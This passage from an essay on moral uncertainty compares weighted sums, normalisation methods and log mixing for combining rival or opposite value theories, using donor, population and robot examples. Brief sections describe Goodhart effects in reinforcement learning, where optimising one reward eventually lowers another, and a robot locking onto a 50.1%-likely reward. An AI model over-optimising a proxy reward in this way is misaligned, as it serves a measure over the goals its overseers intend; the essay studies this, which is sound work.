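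Both rivals strongly conflict with the first theory in Armstrong's sense, since raising one score always lowers the other. Diminishing returns help with only one of them. Increasing returns would make a compromise worse for a mirrored pair. If the two theories scored the population x² and (1 − x)², the middle would give each only 0.25, while a coin toss between the extremes would give each an expected score of 0.5.

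The two rivals also rank every population size in the same order. So if we know only how theories rank outcomes that are certain, we can't tell a mirrored pair from exact opposites. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, study this problem for two people who rank three alternatives in opposite orders, so that both rank the same one second. Efficiency requires choosing this middle alternative whenever it gives a higher weighted sum of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities than either person's favourite does. If the weights are equal and each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, the middle alternative's two utilities must add up to more than 1. With x = 0.5 as the middle alternative, they add up to 1.41 for the mirrored pair and exactly 1 for the exact opposites.

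The frontier can bulge even if only one theory has diminishing returns. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, imagine the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus disagreeing over a policy x, which Caesar scores 1 − x and Bibulus scores √x. The highest score both can reach is 0.62, when x is 0.38. The gain over a coin toss is fairly modest here, although Tomasik says compromise tends to be very attractive even if only one side is risk-averse.

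Echenique and Núñez also define a compromise as the option that maximises the lower of two scores, but they reject these scores. Raising Caesar's score from 0.8 to 1 lowers Bibulus's from about 0.45 to 0, which they take to show that the consuls' utilities are on different scales. They propose scoring each policy by the share of all policies that a consul ranks no higher than that policy. Caesar's score is still 1 − x, but Bibulus's becomes x, so the frontier is straight and the compromise moves to x = 0.5.

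This is a reasonable approach if all we know is how each consul ranks the policies. But a utility function that also ranks lotteries contains more information, which their method discards. It would give our two rivals, √(1 − x) and −√x, identical scores, although only the first allows a good compromise. For an agent who is uncertain about value, the curvature of each function is part of the hypothesis, so she should not remove it.

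### Why correlation misleads

A correlation of exactly −1 between two candidates' scores means that they are exact opposites over the outcomes on the list, but we can learn very little about how much they conflict from a correlation only close to −1.

Suppose there are 101 outcomes, each scored on two theories. Fifty are worth (1, 0), fifty are worth (0, 1), and one is worth (0.95, 0.95). The correlation between the two scores is about −0.98, because almost every outcome that is good on one theory is bad on the other. Yet the agent only has to choose one outcome, and she can choose the one worth 0.95 on both theories, so a good compromise is possible despite the strong negative correlation.

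A strong positive correlation can be just as misleading. Suppose fifty outcomes are disasters worth (−9, −9), one outcome is worth (1, 0) and one is worth (0, 1). The correlation is now about 0.99, because both theories assign the disasters a very low value. But an agent who avoids the disasters has only two outcomes left, and the theories are exact opposites over those two.

Research on reinforcement learning has also found that two reward functions can agree overall but disagree about the best options. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each reward function as a direction and measures the distance between two rewards by the angle between them, ignoring differences that no policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically. If it is below 90 degrees, pursuing one reward almost always raises the other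 at first.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in simulated environments, including small grids and randomly generated networks of states. In each experiment they increased the pressure to maximise one reward and tracked a second. In 19.3% of the experiments, the second reward rose and then fell. They explain this by the shape of the set of achievable behaviours, which has flat faces and corners. As the pressure increases, the policy moves along the faces towards the corner that is best for the reward it is maximising. If the angle between the two rewards is large enough, a different corner is best for the second reward.

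### Happy lives and negative utilitarianism

In the comments on his post, Armstrong describes the conflict between happy lives and negative utilitarianism as a case "where a win for one is a loss for the other". This is true if only the number of lives can vary.

Suppose each life contains 3 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. Classical utilitarianism subtracts suffering from happiness, so each life adds 2 to its total. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so each life subtracts 1 from its total. The theories are therefore exact opposites here. If there is room for at most 10 billion lives, a population of 5 billion is halfway between the best and worst outcomes on either theory, and so no better than a coin toss between 10 billion lives and none.

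Now suppose we could also create lives with the same happiness and no suffering, but only 6 billion of them, because each requires more resources.

| Option | Classical total, in billions | Negative total, in billions | Both rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lives | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 10 billion ordinary lives | 20 | −10 | (1, 0) |
| 5 billion ordinary lives | 10 | −5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 6 billion lives without suffering | 18 | 0 | (0.9, 1) |

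The lives without suffering achieve 90% of the value possible on the classical theory and 100% on the negative one. Only the options have changed. *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises Report* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) shows that the same can happen in negotiations between two parties.

The compromise is better when preventing suffering takes fewer resources. If the available resources could support only 1 billion lives without suffering, using them all that way would give a classical total of 3 billion, or 0.15 after rescaling. The agent could do better by using some of the resources for ordinary lives, but the highest level both theories could reach would be only 0.54. If lives without suffering took no more resources than ordinary ones, the theories would no longer conflict, because 10 billion such lives would be best on the classical theory and no option would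 be better on the negative one.

They can agree because the classical theory doesn't value suffering and tolerates it only when it comes with happiness. Tomasik describes a similar dispute about a company that trains robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer. Critics want the algorithm banned, and the two sides eventually agree that the company may use it only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company wants effective robots and has no interest in their suffering as such, so a painless algorithm that worked equally well would satisfy everyone.

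An exact opposite of negative utilitarianism over all possible outcomes would have to treat suffering as good in itself. Classical utilitarianism doesn't do this, so the two views in Armstrong's example are exact opposites only when suffering comes with every life at a fixed rate. That condition may still hold in many real decisions. For example, a donor choosing between a charity that raises the birth rate and one that lowers it can't make the additional lives free of suffering.

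### Small and unlimited appetites for resources

Theories also differ in how many resources it takes to satisfy them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people with different values could achieve a very good future, imagines that most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians who want as much welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the total utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they want.

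Tomasik estimates that the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars, and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies it belongs to, has about 200 trillion. Someone who values every star in the supercluster equally would therefore lose at most 0.2% of what they value by giving up the Milky Way.

Comparing four pairs of candidates shows the effect of appetite. An easily satisfied candidate's score rises steadily to 1 as its share of the resources grows to 1%, then stays there. An unlimited candidate's score equals its share of the resources. Except in the case of a sign-flipped candidate, each candidate's score depends only on the resources set aside for it.

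| Pair of candidates | Highest level both can reach |
|---|---|
| Easily satisfied and unlimited | 0.99 |
| Two easily satisfied | 1 |
| Two unlimited | 0.5 |
| Easily satisfied and its sign-flipped version | 0.5 |

Compromise is easy when one hypothesis about what is valuable can be satisfied with a small share of the resources, say 1%, and the other only places value on a different use of them. The small share doesn't help if the second hypothesis counts as bad exactly what the first counts as good. Using even 1% is then bad by the second hypothesis, and leaving the other 99% untouched adds nothing it counts as good.

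How easily a candidate can be satisfied also depends on the size of the budget. If the easily satisfied candidate needed half of the resources instead of 1%, the highest level that it and an unlimited candidate could both reach would be 0.67. If it needed all of them, the level would be 0.5, the same as for two unlimited candidates. A theory that would be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy might therefore need all of the donor's £1,000.

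As resources grow, the conflict is increasingly between unlimited preferences. Forethought argues that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, they will devote most of them to the preferences with the most slowly diminishing returns. These preferences need not be altruistic. For example, someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. Once the easily satisfied preferences are met, people with unlimited preferences have to divide the remaining resources. If each of them can benefit only from their own share, dividing the resources is no better than holding a lottery for them.

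The exception is when one use of resources serves two unlimited theories. Suppose only bliss matters on one theory and wisdom matters most on another. If a society can be 90% as blissful as the most blissful one and 90% as wise as the wisest, both theories can reach 0.9, even though neither has diminishing returns. Forethought calls such theories "resource-compatible" and the shared product a "hybrid good".

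Forethought doubts that hybrid goods will often help unlimited theories. The most valuable use of each unit of resources may be very specific on each theory, in which case a use that is nearly ideal on both would be a coincidence. Similar theories can leave less room for compromise than dissimilar ones. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob agree that worship matters but disagree about which god to worship, and both think that nobody can worship two gods at once. Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie's values are closer to Bob's, but she can probably gain more from an agreement with Claudia, since a temple to Annie's god could stand in a protected forest.

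## What does a weighted sum do with rivals and opposites?

If an agent has credence p in a candidate u and credence q in its negative, −u, her weighted sum is

pu + q(−u) = (p − q)u

She therefore acts as if u were the only candidate, with a weight of p − q. If p is larger, she maximises u, and if q is larger, she minimises it. If they are equal, every option totals zero, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer any of them.

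Most of an agent's credence can cancel out in this way. Suppose the donor has 40% credence that a larger population would be better, 38% that a smaller one would be, and 22% in a theory on which only hens matter. After the cancellation, a larger population has a weight of 2% and hens have 22%. Although 78% of her credence is in theories about population, she will help hens unless the stakes are more than eleven times as high on the population theories. If she had 49.95% credence in each population theory and 0.1% in the theory about hens, the theory about hens would settle every decision.

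This makes sense if she has to act now. When a change is equally likely to be good or bad, by the same amount, she has no reason to make it or prevent it. Unlike someone who is certain that population doesn't matter, she would give up a lot to find out which theory is right.

### The one-dimensional case

When one candidate scores x and the other 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is

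px + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x

This is a straight line in x. It slopes upwards if p is above one half, so x = 1 is best, and downwards if p is below one half, so x = 0 is best. No value in between is ever strictly better than both extremes. A lottery between the extremes doesn't help either, because its total is the average of the totals for its outcomes.

The mirrored pair √x and √(1 − x) gives a different answer. Setting the slope of p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x) to zero gives

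x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which moves smoothly with the credence.

| Credence in the candidate that favours a high x | Best x for exact opposites | Best x for the mirrored pair |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| 49.9% | 0 | 0.498 |
| 50% | any | 0.5 |
| 50.1% | 1 | 0.502 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.99 |

A weighted sum can therefore produce compromises, but only where the frontier bulges outward. If dividing the donor's money between nets and hens scores 0.8 on both theories, she divides it whenever her credence in each theory is between 20% and 80%. If dividing it scores 0.5 on both, it never has a higher weighted sum than giving everything to the cause favored by the more likely theory.

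The jump from 0 to 1 makes very little difference to the weighted total, which is what the rule maximizes. At 50.1% credence, x = 1 has a total of 0.501 and x = 0.5 has a total of 0.5. Any drawback to moving x that outweighs this gain of 0.001 would be enough reason to leave it at 0.5. The difference is much larger ex post, since the less likely candidate scores 0 instead of 0.5.

### The robot that is 50.1% sure

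Armstrong's robot, which earns a reward on either the left-hand or the right-hand square, behaves in the same way. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, it has 50.1% credence in the left-hand reward and 49.9% in the right-hand one. That difference of 0.2 percentage points is enough to make it go left and stay there forever, so the right-hand reward becomes irrelevant. This looks like a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

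Armstrong defends the policy by arguing that a maximiser of either reward would have accepted it beforehand, when its reward had an even chance of being the likelier one. The maximiser would have expected to get half of the robot's turns, compared with only a quarter if the robot walked back and forth. Longer stays on each square would bring that quarter closer to one half, but never above it.

Armstrong points out that pursuing the less likely reward, or one picked at random, would be just as good from this ex ante position, so the defence doesn't depend on following the likelier one. The likelier reward has a better chance of being correct, but at 50.1% credence this advantage is very small. Finding out which reward is correct would be far more useful, because it would raise the expected value of a turn from 0.501 to 1. Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, commented that the argument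 assumes the robot can't learn anything more about its reward, and that if it can, treating its current best guess as final is almost always a mistake.

Armstrong's conclusion that we shouldn't unduly fear this behaviour has four conditions. The robot must maximise the weighted sum, not just the most likely reward. This makes no difference for the two squares, because the rewards never coincide and are equally easy to obtain, but in general it does. The right reward must also be among the candidates, and its credence must not be unfairly low. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to ensure, because a learning process that favours simple hypotheses will give too little credence to a complicated reward such as human flourishing. If the right reward is more likely than not to be the underdog, an agent maximising it would no longer accept the policy ex ante.

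The rewards must also be on a suitable common scale. Otherwise the robot will put most of its effort into whichever rewards are easiest to raise, and among many candidates some will happen to be easy. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the prize.

If the right reward has diminishing returns, the robot's candidates must include rewards with diminishing returns. Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes partly because they know their values are not linear. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both.

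### How diminishing returns change the robot's route

To show the effect, Armstrong makes the returns diminish very slowly. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. With natural logarithms, this is 0.18 after 100 turns and 0.07 after a million. He also discounts future turns, because without discounting the robot would have no best policy.

The robot now returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither of its credences is zero. If it stayed on the left-hand square, the total discounted value of its remaining turns there would shrink towards zero. The value of crossing to the right-hand square would stay the same, because the robot would not be using up the returns there. Crossing would eventually become the better choice, and the robot would later cross back for the same reason.

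"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. Suppose the robot has 99% credence in the left-hand reward, and its next turn on the right-hand square would be worth 1 if the right-hand reward were correct. Even if crossing took no time, the robot would stay on the left until 0.99/(log n + 1) fell below 0.01, which takes more than 10⁴² turns. Slowly diminishing returns change the robot's behavior a lot at 50.1% credence but hardly at all when one candidate is much likelier.

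Diminishing returns make no difference if the second hypothesis is the first with its sign flipped. If the robot has 50.1% credence that turns on the left are good and 49.9% credence that they are equally bad, the weighted sum gives each turn 0.501 − 0.499 = 0.002 times its value under the first hypothesis. This product shrinks as the turns go by but never becomes negative, so the robot stays on the left.

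One commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* worried about a robot that doesn't know how quickly returns diminish. If it averages over several possible functions, those with the most slowly diminishing returns will probably dominate the average, because they assign the largest values to long stays. Armstrong replied that the functions should be renormalised to prevent this, so the outcome again depends on the choice of scale.

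### Harsanyi's theorem

The main formal argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who was interested in how the good of a society depends on the good of its members. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his aggregation theorem with three conditions:

- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
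- Each individual's ranking does too.
- If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The theorem says that some choice of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions for the individuals, added together, then gives the overall ranking.

We can replace the individuals with candidate utility functions, and the overall ranking with the agent's ranking. If she satisfies the three conditions, she must rank her options by a weighted sum of these functions, with positive weights.

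Suppose two candidates are exact opposites, scoring x and 1 − x. Both give a guaranteed x of 0.5 the same expected score as a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, so by the third condition the agent must be indifferent between the guarantee and the toss. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss can't be better than the better of its two outcomes, so she can't strictly prefer the middle to both extremes. To have that preference, she must either give up expected utility theory or rank the guarantee and the toss differently even though both candidates score them equally. Log mixing does favour the middle, so it must break one of the conditions.

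Someone who wants a compromise may be willing to give up the requirement that an impartial ranking of lotteries obey expected utility theory, or the requirement that unanimity ex ante be decisive. Greaves reports doubts about both. People who think equality is valuable in itself have a reason to care how a lottery turns out, as well as what each person could expect from it.

The theorem also leaves the weights open. Each function's unit is arbitrary, and Greaves notes that if we choose different units, the sum generally fails to represent the overall ranking. The conditions also don't constrain how the weights relate to credences. An agent with 99% credence in nets who gives nets and hens equal weight satisfies all three conditions. If every lottery is available and zero weights are allowed, each option on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum. So for a single choice, the theorem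 supports adding the candidates up but doesn't determine which efficient option to take, because the scales have to come from a normalisation.

### Why the scale matters so much for opposites

Multiplying a candidate by a number has the same effect on the decision as multiplying its credence by that number. Suppose the agent multiplies −u by s and leaves u unchanged. Her total is then (p − sq)u, and if these are her only candidates, she ranks options as −u does when its credence is above 1/(1 + s). This threshold is 50% if s is 1, but only 10% if s is 9. A method that scales u and −u differently therefore favours one of them before the agent has considered any evidence.

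*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents work Armstrong did with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, includes an axiom against this. The axiom, called utility reflection, requires the normalised version of −u to be the negative of the normalised version of u. Armstrong compared several methods, including these three:

- Range normalisation divides each function by the difference between its best and worst scores.
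- Best-minus-mean normalisation divides it by the difference between its best score and its average score over all policies.
- Variance normalisation divides it by its standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically are from the average. This gives every function a variance of 1.

He found that range and variance satisfy utility reflection, but best minus mean does not. Flipping a function's sign swaps its best and worst scores but leaves the range and variance unchanged. However, it turns the distance from the average to the best score into the distance from the average to the worst, which can be very different.

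Suppose an agent has 100 policies, and u gives one of them a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The average score is 0.01, so the best is 0.99 above the average. On −u, the best score is 0 and the average is −0.01, so the best is 0.01 above the average. Best-minus-mean normalisation divides u by 0.99 and −u by 0.01, so it scales −u up 99 times as much as u.

| Method | Divisor for u | Divisor for −u | Credence above which −u takes control |
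|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Best minus mean | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Variance | 0.0995 | 0.0995 | 50% |

With 98% credence in u and 2% in −u, the agent would avoid the only policy that is any good according to u. She would do this because of −u, even though a policy picked at random is 99% likely to be perfect according to −u. The method treats the gain from choosing the best policy over a random one as equally important for every candidate, so it inflates that gain most where it is smallest.

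Armstrong nevertheless liked this method for a long time because, as he explains in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, it gives every utility function an equal chance to move the outcome from a random policy towards its own ideal. He also came to doubt whether "a random policy" is well defined. If the agent can describe the same behaviour in many ways, the average depends on how she lists her policies.

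*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* gives another way to see why u and −u have the same range. Armstrong asks how much utility a maximiser of u would give up to stop its "nemesis", a maximiser of −u, from taking control of the decision. The answer is the range of u. A maximiser of −u would give up the same amount to keep its own nemesis, a maximiser of u, from taking control.

### The case for range and its costs

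Economists have also defended range normalisation with axioms. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken the axioms of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem on collective choice. They show that, for preferences over lotteries, the only rule that satisfies the weaker versions is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them up. Under this rule, the comparison of two options can depend on which others are available. Dhillon and Mertens accept this because they think we can only tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another by comparing both with further options.

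The choice of options can greatly affect the result. Ted Lockhart proposed normalising the range separately in each decision. With only two options, every theory that isn't indifferent then gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so the option favoured by the theories with more total credence always wins. Devon, who had 75% credence that fish don't matter, would buy the fish curry however terrible it was on the other theory. Normalising by variance, or by the difference between the best and mean values, has the same effect when there are only two options.

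In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) call a method narrow if it sets a separate scale for each decision. They show that narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions. They prefer broad methods, which set one scale for all the decisions an agent might face. A broad method can treat a choice about lying as trivial for a utilitarian and very important for a Kantian. It is harder to use, because the agent needs to know roughly how her present options compare with all the possible ones.

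The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that broad range normalisation can't be applied to classical utilitarianism, which puts no limit on how good or bad an option can be and so has no finite range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a case in which the range is finite but the result is still hard to accept. An agent has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that divides all actions into permitted and forbidden. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

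Range normalisation makes the difference between a permitted and a forbidden action under absolutism as large as the whole utilitarian scale. She must therefore tell the truth, and this would hold even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. A scale that treats a theory and its opposite symmetrically can still be unfair between theories with different structures.

### Equal say and the case for variance

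Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a normalisation should give theories with equal credence equal influence, which they call "equal say". They too reject best minus mean because it treats a theory and its inversion differently, and they reject mean minus worst because it has the opposite bias. Normalising by variance does better in the murderer case. An absolutist theory has many options at each end of its scale, so its variance is large for its range, and dividing by the standard deviation reduces its influence.

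They give two formal arguments for variance. The first treats each theory as a point whose coordinates are the scores it gives the options. Theories that give every option the same score have no influence on any decision, and these theories form a line. The further a theory is from this line, the more influence it has. With two options, a theory that scores them 4 and 1 is three times as far from the line as one that scores them 3 and 4. Ordinary distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation, so setting every theory at the same distance gives them all the same variance.

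The result depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest change in any one score, the same argument leads to range normalisation. If we add up the changes in all the scores, it leads to a method based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that this argument alone doesn't settle which method to use.

The other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent's credence is distributed, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one theory. The chance that this reverses her choice between two options is proportional to the difference between their scores on that theory. If her choice is reversed, the new choice is better by that same difference, according to the theory. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and the average squared difference over all pairs of options is proportional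 to the variance. It seems right to count the size of the gain, since changing a decision about a pinprick matters less than changing one about a million lives. If we cared only about the chance of changing the decision, we would average the differences without squaring them, which leads to another method.

### Armstrong's objections to variance

Armstrong's first objection is that variance normalisation is sensitive to duplicates. Suppose the donor can give £1,000 to nets, give it to hens or keep it. Nets score 1 on the human-welfare theory, hens score 1 on the farm-suffering theory, and all other scores are 0, so both theories have a standard deviation of 0.47. With 52% credence in the human-welfare theory, she chooses nets. Now her bank offers two ways of paying the nets charity, and she counts them as separate options. The standard deviation rises to 0.5 for the human-welfare theory and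 falls to 0.43 for the farm-suffering theory. Nets now total 1.04 and hens 1.11, so she gives to hens. The duplicate wouldn't affect range normalisation, because it doesn't change either theory's best or worst score.

The donor could avoid this by giving the two payment methods, combined, the probability that the single method had before. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by the probability the agent gives them before she has any evidence, and Armstrong agrees that the objection is weaker with such a weighting. But when there are infinitely many possible options, the variance isn't defined without a weighting, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it's doubtful that there is a principled way to choose one.

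He worries more about irrelevant information. Suppose an agent has to make a choice that scores 0 or 1 on some theory. The standard deviation over the two policies is 0.5. Now suppose she will first see whether a proposal is in blue or black ink. The two colours are equally likely, and the colour doesn't matter on any theory. She now has four policies, because she can choose separately for each colour, and they score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviation falls to 0.35, although the best and worst scores are the same.

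If the theories have nothing at stake outside this choice, they are all scaled up equally and nothing changes. But if she might face a different choice instead, theories with more at stake in the choice about the proposal gain influence because of the ink. Armstrong concludes that an agent using variance can't safely ignore details that are irrelevant according to every theory she considers.

This objection works against variance over complete policies, as in Armstrong's setup. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead average the variance over the separate decisions an agent might face. Splitting one decision into two equally likely versions, one for each colour, leaves that average unchanged. Their method therefore seems to avoid the problem in the ink example, though it still requires probabilities for all those decisions.

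The choice between range and variance doesn't matter for exact opposites, because both scale u and −u by the same factor. It does matter when there is a third candidate with a different shape, or when two candidates are only near-opposites.

### Swamping

If an agent doesn't normalise, a theory with huge stakes can determine her decisions even when she thinks it is almost certainly false. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this swamping. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value a life equally, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

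Most defenders of the weighted sum want it to be sensitive to how much is at stake on each theory, but this sensitivity also causes swamping. Makins describes a lottery winner who has 40% credence in a theory on which a gift to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and a gift to family scores 10, and 60% credence in a theory on which they score 40 and 60. The weighted sum is 424 for the charity and 40 for family. Favoring the charity seems reasonable, given how much more is at stake on the less likely theory. But Makins notes that the same sensitivity lets a very unlikely theory determine the result if its numbers are large enough.

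When a theory has enormous stakes, its opposite cancels it only if the agent's credences in the two match almost perfectly. Suppose a theory puts 10¹² units at stake, and the agent has a credence of 0.0001% in it and 0.00009% in its negative. The difference is one in ten million, but multiplied by the stakes it comes to 100,000 units. So when the stakes are large, it matters a great deal whether a sign-flipped candidate deserves the same credence as the original.

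Infinite stakes are harder for a weighted sum to handle. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) considers an agent with some credence in a theory on which an option is infinitely good and some in a theory on which it is infinitely bad. In ordinary arithmetic, infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the opposites don't cancel and the weighted sum gives no answer. Some philosophers use surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that can be subtracted from each other. The two infinite values then cancel if the credences are equal, but if the credences differ by any ordinary amount, however small, the remainder outweighs every theory with finite stakes.

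MacAskill and colleagues reply that small chances of enormous value are a problem for decision theory in general, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. A person might avoid the problem in her own life by having a utility function with an upper limit, for example, but a morally uncertain agent can't impose a limit on every theory she takes seriously. Total utilitarianism has no limit, because each extra happy person adds the same value however many already exist. Even a small credence in one such theory is enough for it to swamp the others.

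Normalisation prevents swamping by limiting how large a theory's scores can be relative to the others, but Baker argues that this makes the rule unacceptably insensitive to stakes. Broad normalisation is less vulnerable to this objection than narrow normalisation, since some decisions can still matter more than others on a given theory. However, it doesn't allow more to be at stake overall on one theory than on another. If the donor became convinced that, on one of her theories, morality mattered twice as much as she had thought, the normalised sum would stay the same.

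Makins proposes a different way to limit swamping. The agent should ask how much she would want an option if a theory were true, and weight these desires, rather than the values the theories assign, by her credences in the theories. She may think that a theory with astronomical stakes could be true and still know that it would move her only moderately if it were. Makins argues that this isn't irrational, because rationality doesn't require any particular degree of commitment to morality. The method also puts all the scores on one scale, the strength of the agent's own desires.

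Suppose the donor would want a larger population if one theory were true, and would want a smaller population half as strongly if the rival theory were true. Her total is then (p − 0.5q)u, so the theory that favours a smaller population needs more than two thirds of her credence to win. Her other concerns can also prevent the conflict from being exact. If she would rather not spend the money whichever theory is true, her desires in the two cases agree about something even though the theories don't.

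Makins accepts that swamping can return for an agent whose desires closely follow each theory's stakes, but argues that this isn't objectionable, because the agent really does care that much. This answer is plausible for people who balance morality against other things. It offers little to someone who wants only to do what is right, because her desires would match the theories' stakes and swamping would return.

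## What changes when candidates are mixed through a logarithm or another concave function?

A weighted sum can give nothing to a candidate that has 49.9% of the agent's credence. The agent can avoid this by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm or a square root, to each candidate's score before adding the results. A concave function gets flatter as its input grows, so raising a low score counts for more than raising a high score by the same amount. A logarithm rises as much when a score goes from 0.1 to 0.2 as when it goes from 0.5 to 1.

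### Three formulas that sound alike

Suppose the donor has 60% credence in the human-welfare theory and 40% in the farm-suffering theory, and has to choose one of three grants. A score of 0 means that a grant does no good on that theory. She could use any of these formulas, where ln is the natural logarithm:

- The logarithm of the weighted sum is ln(p₁U₁ + p₂U₂).
- Log mixing uses the weighted sum of the logarithms, p₁ ln U₁ + p₂ ln U₂.
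- The smooth minimum is −(1/k) ln(p₁e^(−kU₁) + p₂e^(−kU₂)), where k is a positive number that she chooses.

| | Grant A | Grant B | Grant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for human welfare | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Score for farm suffering | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | **0.64** | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Logarithm of the weighted sum | **−0.45** | −0.49 | −0.69 |
| Log mixing | −0.92 | **−0.54** | −0.69 |
| Smooth minimum with k = 10 | 0.19 | 0.49 | **0.50** |

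Taking the logarithm of the weighted sum doesn't change the donor's choice, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. But it can change her choice between lotteries if she averages the logarithms of the possible totals. A coin toss between grants with totals of 1 and 0.2 has an average total of 0.6, more than grant C's 0.5. But its average logarithm is −0.80, less than grant C's −0.69. Averaging logarithms makes the donor more cautious about risk without making her more inclined to compromise between her theories.

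Log mixing favours balance. It ranks the grants by the weighted product U₁^p₁ × U₂^p₂, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This product is a geometric average, equal to 0.40 for grant A, 0.58 for grant B and 0.50 for grant C. The essay *The Geometric Expectation* treats the average as the meaningful quantity and the logarithm as a convenience. It also compares the rule to Kelly betting, in which a gambler maximises the geometric average of her wealth.

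The smooth minimum approaches the lower of the two scores as k grows, and the weighted sum as k shrinks. The donor chooses grant A when k = 0.1, grant B when k = 1, and grant C when k = 10. Many applications leave out the credences, which makes the formula a negative "log-sum-exp" (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials).

The formulas also require different information about the theories. If the donor doubles every farm-suffering score, each grant's total under log mixing rises by 0.4 × ln 2, so she still chooses grant B, but her choice under the weighted sum changes from grant A to grant B. If she instead adds 1 to every farm-suffering score, she still chooses grant A under the weighted sum, but her choice under log mixing changes from grant B to grant A. So log mixing requires only a zero point for each theory, the weighted sum requires only a common unit, and the smooth minimum requires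 both.

### Exact opposites under log mixing

Suppose one candidate scores x and its exact opposite scores 1 − x, so that zero is each side's worst outcome. With credence p in the first, log mixing maximises

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

The slope is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is positive when x is below p and negative when x is above it. The best choice is therefore

x = p

At 90% credence, x is 0.9, so the less likely candidate still scores 0.1. A weighted sum would set x to 1, and that candidate would score 0. Raising credence from 49.9% to 50.1% only moves x from 0.499 to 0.501, so there is also no sudden jump at 50%.

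Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a version of this result for any two basic options that two theories rank in opposite orders. If the agent may use lotteries and measures each theory's gains from that theory's worst outcome, log mixing gives the same expected scores as a random dictator, which picks each theory's top-ranked option with probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory.

Someone who accepts the weighted sum would count the concession as a loss. At 90% credence, the sum is 0.9 when x = 1 and 0.82 when x = 0.9. For any credence p above one half, the loss is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which reaches its maximum of 0.125 at 75% credence.

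Other concave functions give different shares. Economists often use a family of functions with "constant relative risk aversion", in which a number γ sets how strongly the function curves. For exact opposites, the best x satisfies

x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/γ)

| Function of each score | γ | Best x at 60% credence | Best x at 90% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself (weighted sum) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
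| Square root | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| −1 divided by the score | 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Limit as γ grows (minimum) | infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 90% credence, the logarithm divides the scores nine to one, matching the odds, while the square root divides them 81 to one. The minimum rule, which maximises the lowest score, does not depend on credence and would select the middle even at 99.9%. Within this family, only the logarithm gives the same choice whatever units the candidates' scores are in. With the square root, for example, multiplying one candidate's scores by four doubles its weight.

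Log mixing also chooses x = p for the mirrored pair √x and √(1 − x), because the square roots only halve both logarithms, which doesn't change where the maximum falls. At 90% credence, this gives x = 0.9, which leaves more for the less likely candidate than the weighted sum's 0.99. Log mixing changes which point on the frontier is chosen but not the frontier's shape, so exact opposites still can't both score above 0.5.

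### Scores that have no logarithm

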